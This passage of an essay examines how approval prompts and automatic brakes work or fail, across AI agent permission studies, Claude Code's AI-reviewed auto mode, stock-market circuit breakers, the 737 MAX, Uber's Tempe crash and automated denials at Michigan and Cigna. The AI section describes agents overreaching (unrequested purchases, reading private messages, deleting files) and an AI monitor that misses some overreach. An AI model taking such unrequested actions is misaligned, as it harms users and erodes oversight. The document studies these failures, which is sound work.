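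This is the best result so far for an intervention with trained professionals, but the intervention was hardly a pause, because it gave the physicians new information about which recommendations to examine. Part of the improvement may reflect the ability of three other models to find the planted mistakes. Those models might miss an error that they would all make, and could indicate that wrong advice is sound. The trial also combined the two cues, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything.

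### Asking permission for each action

Reviewers of AI agents have to judge actions instead of answers, usually by allowing or refusing each one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two alternatives. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were needed to do what the user had asked, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

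One group approved or refused every action. In another, a language model had selected in advance which actions needed the participant's approval, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants in the last group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information).

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
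|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action. The rules themselves did little damage, because most of them only required the system to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. When the system asked, they usually said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under standing rules.

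Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks cautious. Every action in the private-information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without blocking anything legitimate, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". In 56 cases, the system requested approval for an overreach action that the participant had rejected in a questionnaire beforehand, and participants approved 24 of them. People in all three groups nevertheless reported a high sense of control.

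Yan can't say why people with standing rules approved more, because nobody asked them for their reasons. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. The result was similar without them, though only 16 people then remained in that group. Not every approval was a lapse of judgement. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call that nobody had requested but many travellers might welcome. No real money or messages were at stake.

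### What replaced the prompts in Claude Code

Requiring approval for every action did best in Yan's experiment, but those participants saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Software developers may see hundreds of prompts, almost all for harmless commands. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

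Most commands deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to use the agent, and in each session the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

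The experiments with doctors did not settle whether people catch a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This experiment is closer to the lender's conditions, with a single error planted among many ordinary cases, and the catch rate was very low. The testers did not have their own code at stake, so developers guarding a real database might do better. But the decline over a session looks much like the drivers' habit with the horn.

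Users treat larger decisions differently. When Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people don't approve everything the agent proposes. A plan also gives them more to judge than a single command does.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans have started in auto mode, in which another AI model does most of the approving. Anthropic's engineering account describes the original process:

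1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits within the project's own folder, which the user can review and reverse.
2. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict on everything else and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model reasons through the case at greater length and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

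The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It usually missed these because the reviewing model treated a vague request as permission for something drastic. In the later comparison, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

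Anthropic sells the agent and gains if customers can leave it running for hours. The comparison also makes auto mode look better than it should, because the alternative was people clicking through prompts by reflex. Many users had already found ways to switch the prompts off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Even so, the prompts caught so little in this test that removing most of them loses very little protection.

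### Whether slowness helps by itself

Waiting might help even if the person has nothing extra to do. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people in virtual reality watched the view from a drone flying at night and had about 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. One AI assistant gave its opinion immediately and was right 78% of the time. Another took roughly one to one and a half seconds and was right 90% of the time. When the assistant was wrong, participants were right in 50.2% of cases with the fast assistant and 61.1% with the slow one.

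Because the assistants differed in both speed and accuracy, the experiment can't show that the delay caused the difference. But people resisted bad advice less when it came from the assistant that gave more of it, which suggests that the delay may have mattered. The slow assistant may have helped because people had already looked at the object, or even answered, before its opinion arrived. In that case, the delay worked as a form of deciding first. Baker and colleagues also simulated groups of eight by combining individual answers. The simulated groups reached 74% with wrong advice from the fast assistant and 100% with wrong advice from the slow one, but no actual group worked together.

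In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants who took more than 34 seconds to judge whether a piece of content was true were right 74.1% of the time, against 67.3% for quicker judgements. But participants chose their own pace, so those who took longer may have been more interested or better informed. The paper presents the result as a reason to test forced delays, not as proof that they work.

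A delay could even increase trust in the machine. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's answers. Those who waited 2 seconds found the answers less thoughtful than those who waited longer did, but the delay didn't change how people used the chatbot. A reviewer who has to wait for a credit score might likewise conclude that the software assessed the application carefully.

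### Which pauses are worth the time

The evidence for deciding first or waiting is strongest for ordinary people doing tasks they can largely check on the screen. It has helped them reject bad advice but has not made them more accurate overall. Deciding first did not help doctors interpreting heart sounds. There is some evidence for approving actions individually when there are few of them, the descriptions are plain and refusal is often the right answer. After dozens of routine prompts, approval mostly adds delay. An "ask" rule has the same weakness, because it protects the user only as well as the later approval does. The nudge trial supports warning trained physicians about particular answers, provided that whatever produces the warnings can recognise the error.

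At the lender, a 30-second wait on each of 1,200 files would take ten hours, which is longer than the reviewer's working day. Hiding the score until the reviewer has decided would add much less time if the pace limit already allowed three minutes a file, because the reviewer should be using those minutes to form a judgement.

The reviewer would then need a way to handle disagreements with the software. Suppose the reviewer is right on 97% of files, the software on 99%, and their errors are independent. Over a day's 160 files, they would disagree about six times, and the software would be right in three-quarters of those cases. A reviewer who always accepted the software's answer would usually be correct, but would never catch the software's errors. To do better, the reviewer would have to recheck the income records after each disagreement. If that took ten minutes a file, it would take an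 hour a day, and the pace limit would have to fall from 160 files to about 140.

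## When do automatic brakes cause harm themselves?

A hold point that doesn't improve judgement mostly wastes time, but an automatic brake can do more damage because it acts without waiting for anyone, possibly on bad information. Supporters of the engineering view accept that risk where a hazard develops faster than people can react. On the team view, the brake is part of the joint system, and it can overrule an operator who was right or confuse one who doesn't know what the brake is doing. People may also behave differently because they know the brake is there. Stock markets have an unusually detailed public record of these problems. US exchanges have used automatic brakes since 1988, and regulators have reconstructed several incidents to the second.

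### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to the regulators' account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. in New York. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion and tracked the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

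That was a kind of pace limit, but it depended on trading volume rather than on new demand. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If alarmed traders then pass contracts back and forth among themselves and the volume doubles, the program sells 3,600, although nobody new wants to buy.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic brake at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The brake trips when a cascade of automatic orders would move the price too far, which for this contract meant six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place, and an auction then set a new price. When trading resumed,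 prices stabilised and soon began to rise. The timing is consistent with the pause having caused the recovery, but one case can't prove it.

Many individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism for slowing trading in a stock, but other exchanges weren't bound by it. According to CME Group, orders moved to venues with fewer buyers, and shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent while the index futures were already recovering. CME had an interest in pointing this out, since the heavy selling had begun on its own exchange. Still, the New York mechanism had the same gap as Railway's dashboard, which didn't cover commands sent by another route. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

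The market-wide brake didn't trip. It required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell about 9%. Even a larger fall might not have tripped it, because under the rules at the time the 10% brake stopped working at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the selling began.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Regulators responded with pauses in single stocks, which they later replaced with price bands. The LULD Plan (for "limit up–limit down") and a 2024 order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, explain how the bands work:

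1. A central data processor calculates a stock's average price over the previous five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that average. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the original widths as 5% either way for large or heavily traded stocks and 10% for the rest. At 5%, a stock averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25.
3. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at that price.
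4. If they don't, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and it can extend the pause by another five.

The band is a hard limit that immediately blocks mistaken trades. The pause allows for bigger moves that the news justifies, which a hard limit alone would prevent.

MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) sets out the market-wide brake's longer history of adjustment. The thresholds were originally set in Dow points, so as share prices rose, a smaller percentage fall could trip the brake. A 350-point fall was about 5.4% when the exchanges chose that threshold in January 1997, but only 4.54% when it tripped the brake that October. Trading resumed half an hour later, then the Dow fell another 200 points and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were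 far too low. The market had fallen as much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that buyers had run out.

Since a redesign in 2012, the brake has responded to percentage falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Trading stopped at the 7% threshold four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

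| Date | Trading stopped (New York time) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading as planned, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But CME staff learned of each halt on a conference call and manually stopped futures trading about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

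The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so they were partly judging their own system. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But the halts also increased trading and supported purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest, and the paper concludes that they helped overall.

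Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the trading halts were necessary. He says in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices neared the threshold. If he is right, these were false trips, in which the brake worked as designed but stopped a market that was functioning properly.

### Knight Capital had alerts but no brake

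Even a brake that sometimes trips falsely may be much better than no brake. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty trading program. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who didn't copy new software to one of eight servers. An old program on that server no longer registered when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes it turned 212 small orders into four million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

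Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff did see a large position building up. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, which the position would have passed in about a second at that morning's average rate. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

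Knight's technicians then tried to repair the system while it was running. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old program on those servers too. Knight's staff had full authority to disconnect the system, but no procedure for deciding when to do so. An automatic limit on the account would occasionally have interrupted legitimate trading, but would probably have kept the loss small.

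### When people rush to beat the brake

A brake that everyone knows about can also cause the event it is meant to stop. Traders who expect a market halt may sell while they still can, and their selling pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the "magnet effect".

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain it with a mathematical model. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) describes the simplest version, which has two investors, one more optimistic about the stock than the other. Trading stops for the day if

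*S*(*t*) ≤ (1 − α) × *S*(0)

where *S*(*t*) is the price at time *t*, *S*(0) is the opening price, and α is the fall that trips the brake.

Without a brake, the price is an average of what the two investors think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth. Suppose the optimist has 80% of the wealth and thinks the stock is worth $100, while the pessimist thinks it is worth $90. The price is then about $98. The optimist borrows to buy extra shares, and the risk is tolerable as long as they can sell some whenever the price drops. Once the market closes they can't sell, and a further fall in value could leave them unable to repay. So before it closes they must sell every share they bought with borrowed money. Only the pessimist can buy these shares, and will pay no more than $90.

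The price at closure therefore depends only on the pessimist, however little wealth they have. The optimist anticipates this and starts selling early. The fall is larger when pessimists have less of the wealth. If the two had equal wealth, the price without a brake would be about $95, so it could fall by only $5.

The model implies that data from before the brake existed will understate how often it will trip, because traders were not yet rushing to trade before it tripped. A regulator who relies on such data may choose a threshold that is too tight. However, a tighter brake in the model also makes very large daily price swings rarer. In the published version, it can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

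Chen and his co-authors tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased. This pattern fits the magnet effect. But bad news can also drive a market towards a threshold and make it volatile, so the pattern is weaker evidence for the effect than it seems.

### China's four-day experiment

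China introduced a market-wide brake on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the brake that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying that the brake was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good.

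The design repeated the faults that the American brake had in 1997. The thresholds were close together and low for a volatile market, and reaching the second closed the market for the day. After the first halt, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from trading until the next morning.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second records of Chinese index futures. As the market neared a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, but the probability of a price fall and ordinary volatility did not increase. Jumps did not become more likely in a comparison period without the brake. Traders were also in more of a hurry to trade near the threshold, while the supply of orders to trade against stayed about the same. This suggests the rush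 came in bursts, which would not show up in an average. But the brake existed for only four trading days, and it tripped on two of them.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds in the United States. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% before reversing, and on 16 March it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%. After each halt that month the index also fell further than 7%, which the group took as a sign that the threshold hadn't been pulling it down. This inference is weak, because the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt. On 16 March they had almost no time to act before the halt, since the market hit the threshold one second after opening. Only the halt on 18 March followed a long, gradual decline.

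Chen advises setting thresholds wide relative to a market's normal volatility and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. A wide threshold may have little downside in a market with few panics, but it would not have protected Knight.

The same rush could happen at the lender. If loan brokers learn that the lender will review only 160 files a day, they will send everything at nine in the morning, including applications that aren't ready. The reviewer would then spend some of the day's limited time on incomplete files.

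### The Boeing 737 MAX

Automatic brakes can cause harm when they act on false readings, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX. An automatic function called MCAS was meant to stop the plane's nose from rising too steeply. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In October 2018, on Lion Air Flight 610, a sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the oncoming air read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots kept countering it until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a similar failure on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 killed 157 people.

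The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If it had compared their readings, it could have detected the disagreement and done nothing. That would have been a good safe state, because the wings were not at a dangerous angle.

MCAS also had a great deal of power over the aircraft. Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees each time. When a pilot corrected the movement with the trim switches on the control column, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later, so the limit on each movement did not limit the total.

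The pilots could hardly have known what was happening. Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals, and on most of these aircraft the warning for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work. Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise the problem and respond in about four seconds. A US congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In Hollnagel's terms, Boeing had underestimated the time needed to evaluate the situation, which the crews had to do amid several other alarms.

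Pilots could stop the function by cutting the power to the stabiliser's motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut the power and reached their destination. The Ethiopian crew cut it too, but at their speed the force of the air made the stabiliser too hard to turn by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override has to work in the conditions where people will need it, and nobody had made sure that this one did.

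The US aviation regulator approved a redesign of MCAS in 2020. The system now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises dangerously, and its action is always weak enough for the pilots to counter with the control column. Pilots also train for its failure. The ground collision system on F-16s had followed much the same principle from the start, since its designers put doing no harm ahead of preventing crashes.

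### Überlingen and the question of who has priority

In other accidents, the automatic system gives the correct instruction and a person contradicts it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the two aircraft's collision avoidance systems, which coordinate by radio, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, while the cargo crew followed its collision avoidance system. Both aircraft descended and collided about 36 seconds later, killing all 71 people on board.

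The controller's instruction would have worked if the cargo plane had stayed level, and the automatic instructions would have worked if both crews had followed them. The controller had no display showing the automatic instructions, so he repeated his own. German investigators found that the rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller and the other followed the automatic system.

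International rules now require pilots to follow the machine's instruction even if a controller says the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

Giving the two automatic systems priority over the controller makes sense here because they have more recent information and can choose opposite directions for the two aircraft. But it would be a bad general rule. On the 737 MAX, giving the machine priority killed people because its information was wrong and nothing checked it. Both cases support settling the order of priority in advance, based on who has the better information about that particular hazard, and telling everyone involved when the brake acts. At Überlingen, the controller became another source of error because nobody had told him that the brake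 had acted.

### Emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking is the safety brake that most people are likely to own, and the evidence for it is good. In January 2025, a partnership of US carmakers and NHTSA, the national road safety agency, published a study of millions of crashes. It estimated that the system reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Versions that detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only about 9%.

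These systems also sometimes brake suddenly with no obstacle ahead. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of such braking. Six of the complaints reported a collision with minor injuries. The 278 complaints amount to roughly one for every 6,000 cars, but this isn't the rate of false activations, since many drivers won't have complained and some may have been mistaken. To pass the tests in NHTSA's 2024 rule for emergency braking, a car has to stop for a vehicle or pedestrian in its path, and must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or when it passes between two parked cars.

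### Missed trips and false trips

A brake that trips more readily misses fewer real hazards but makes more unnecessary stops. When the hazard is rare, most trips will be false, just as most alarms are false at a plant with few real faults.

Suppose the lender runs a test each morning that halts its software if decisions look abnormal. Over 1,000 working days the software is faulty on four. The test catches 90% of faults and gives a false alarm on 5% of normal days. On average it will halt the software on 3.6 of the four faulty days and about 50 of the 996 normal ones, so only about one halt in 15 is justified.

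The lender could make the threshold stricter. It could also add more tests, as Boeing did when it made MCAS use both sensors. The table assumes that the tests are equally accurate and fail independently.

| What halts the software | Faulty days caught, out of 4 | False halts in 1,000 days | Share of halts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 3.6 | 50 | 7% |
| Either of two tests | 4.0 | 97 | 4% |
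| Both of two tests | 3.2 | 2.5 | 57% |
| Any two of three tests | 3.9 | 7 | 35% |

Requiring any two of three tests to trigger before halting catches more faulty days and causes fewer false halts than using a single test. Compared with requiring both of two tests, it catches about 0.65 more faulty days but adds about 4.7 false halts, so the third test is worth having if a missed faulty day does more than about seven times as much harm as a false halt.

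The assumption most likely to fail is that the three tests are independent. If they all rely on the same income records, an error in those records can make all three wrong at once, and they then protect the lender no better than a single test.

The lender can also make each false halt less harmful by making it shorter. A halt that staff can clear in twenty minutes does applicants little harm, while one that lasts all day delays 1,200 of them. The stock exchanges have also shortened their halts. In 1988 their first threshold stopped trading for an hour and the second for two hours, but since 2012 each has stopped it for 15 minutes.

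## Do brakes survive the pressure for speed?

A well-designed brake offers no protection if the organisation switches it off. The organisation can also weaken a brake without removing it, by loosening a threshold or leaving too few people to do the checking. At the lender, the manager who wanted 1,200 decisions a day could raise the pace limit from 160 files to 400. Each file would then get 72 seconds instead of three minutes, and nobody would notice a difference until the bad decisions came to light.

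### Two theories of how brakes wear away

People rarely have the time or information to work as carefully as the rules assume. Hollnagel describes the result as an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which people check less when the demand for output rises and get less done when safety comes first. He doesn't treat the shortcuts as misconduct, because the same adjustments that sometimes cause accidents also make everyday work possible.

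Hollnagel (2023), in *Human factors in control*, gives an example from air traffic control. The standard wording of one instruction to an arriving aircraft takes 4.7 seconds to say, and the shortened version that controllers use takes 3.0 seconds. Each arrival needs about 14 transmissions, so 50 arrivals an hour need about 700. If every transmission took 4.7 seconds, controllers would be talking for about 55 minutes of every hour, not counting the pilots' readbacks. At 3.0 seconds each, they would talk for 35 minutes. The standard wording is meant to prevent misunderstandings, but controllers could not use it all the time at that level of traffic.

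Hollnagel credits the law of stretched systems to Lawrence Hirschhorn and gives it as "every system is stretched to operate at its full capacity". When something relieves the pressure, an organisation uses the added capacity to do more, and faster, until there is no slack again. Suppose a better screen lets the lender's reviewer check a file in two minutes instead of three. The reviewer could check the usual 160 files and have 160 minutes left for difficult cases. The law predicts that the lender will instead raise the limit to 240 files.

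Both theories are easy to apply after an accident, when almost any decision can look insufficiently thorough. To be useful, they must make predictions that could prove false. The trade-off would be in doubt if people checked just as carefully as deadlines tightened, or lapsed just as often when they had plenty of time. The law would be in doubt if organisations made their work more efficient and kept the gain as a safety margin for years. Accident reports are a poor source of evidence against either theory, because an organisation whose brakes hold seldom has an accident to investigate.

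Taken literally, the law has some counterexamples. US stock exchanges have kept market-wide halts since 1988, even though trading has become much faster. The halts may have lasted because no trading firm can switch them off to get ahead of its competitors.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

Several reasonable-sounding decisions can remove most of a system's protection, as happened before an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed those decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

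The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

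At that point the software was designed to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. Uber's engineers had added the delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for nothing. The software gave the driver no alert during that second. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually.

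When the delay began in Tempe, the car was about 22 m from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. It needed about 27 m to stop at Uber's deceleration limit of 7 m/s², so braking could no longer have prevented a collision, but it could have made it less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph. Braking from the start of the delay would have reduced that to about 18 mph, on a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build up force.

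Other protections were missing by then.

| Uber's decision | Reason | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back emergency braking for one second | False alarms | The safety driver, without an alert |
| Switch off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking in autonomous mode | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes couldn't rank competing commands | Uber's braking, which was weaker in some respects, and the driver |
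| Use one operator per car instead of two | A tablet had simplified the second operator's task, and Uber could run more cars | One driver, with more to do |
| Rarely review video of the drivers | None recorded | The driver's self-discipline |

Each of the first three decisions left the driver to make up for what it removed. Suppose the factory braking, the driver and a second operator would each miss one hazard in ten, independently of one another. Leaving only the driver would raise the share of hazards missed from one in a thousand to one in ten. The real figures are unknown, and two people in the same car aren't fully independent, but the driver alone would clearly miss more hazards than all three together.

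While the car was moving on public roads, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone where she was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and the company's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors.

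The change from two operators to one closely fits the law of stretched systems. The tablet made the work easier, and Uber used the gain to put more cars on the road about five months before the crash. The trade-off explains Uber's choices better than the driver's, since she wasn't short of time. The NTSB attributed her inattention to automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

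These choices were avoidable despite the technical problems. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, its engineers had changed the radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. Uber left the factory braking on, removed the one-second delay, and put two operators in each car again. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed perfect sensors.

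Uber also lowered its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, which shows that an organisation can give up speed for safety, at least after someone has died. Nobody could find out whether Uber would have kept the lower limit under commercial pressure, because it sold its self-driving division to Aurora in January 2021.

### Michigan's automatic accusations of fraud

The final failure in Tempe took seconds, but Michigan's unemployment agency had almost two years to stop a system that was falsely accusing people of fraud.

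From October 2013 to August 2015, software called MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost their job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the weeks when they reported no income. The software then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud without any employee examining the case.

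Claimants faced penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds. When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings, it reversed 93% of them.

The agency's managers had the authority to require human review at any time, but they ended the fully automatic findings only in 2015, amid a federal lawsuit. Until then, the system's errors looked like successes, because each false accusation counted as a fraud detected and the penalties brought in money. The agency had also cut staff when it introduced the software, so restoring human review would have meant finding people to do it. Claimants who never saw the questionnaire couldn't object in time, and the software treated their silence as grounds for finding them guilty.

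In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court confirmed that claimants could sue the state for damages over violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. This gave many of them some redress, seven years or more after the accusations.

### Cigna's claim reviews

The American health insurer Cigna had people in the loop when it denied claims. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of a Cigna process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), which checks a test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. According to former employees, the doctors signed off on these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

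Internal records showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. At three minutes per claim, the time the lender's reviewer needs, the same work would have taken 15,000 hours, enough to occupy about 47 doctors full time for the two months.

Doctors formally had the power to approve claims, but Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. He defended the process as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

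People higher up had the authority to stop the whole process. One former executive said that colleagues had wondered whether it was legal and asked the company's lawyers, who approved it. The financial case for continuing was strong. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would then refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Cigna added the test, although it had acknowledged in an internal presentation that patients would have a bad experience and might pay more.

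In another document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, denials of the nerve test would lead to about 890 appeals a year, and nobody would look again at the other 16,910. A low appeal rate is therefore weak evidence that the decisions were right. A congressional letter quoted in a follow-up ProPublica report raised this concern and pointed to Cigna's decisions on authorising treatment in advance, where about 80% of appealed denials were overturned. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all PxDx denials that would be overturned on review could be much lower.

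Cigna disputes this account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that no patient is denied care, since the review happens after treatment. In its answer to a class action in California, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It had earlier argued that the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the process, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

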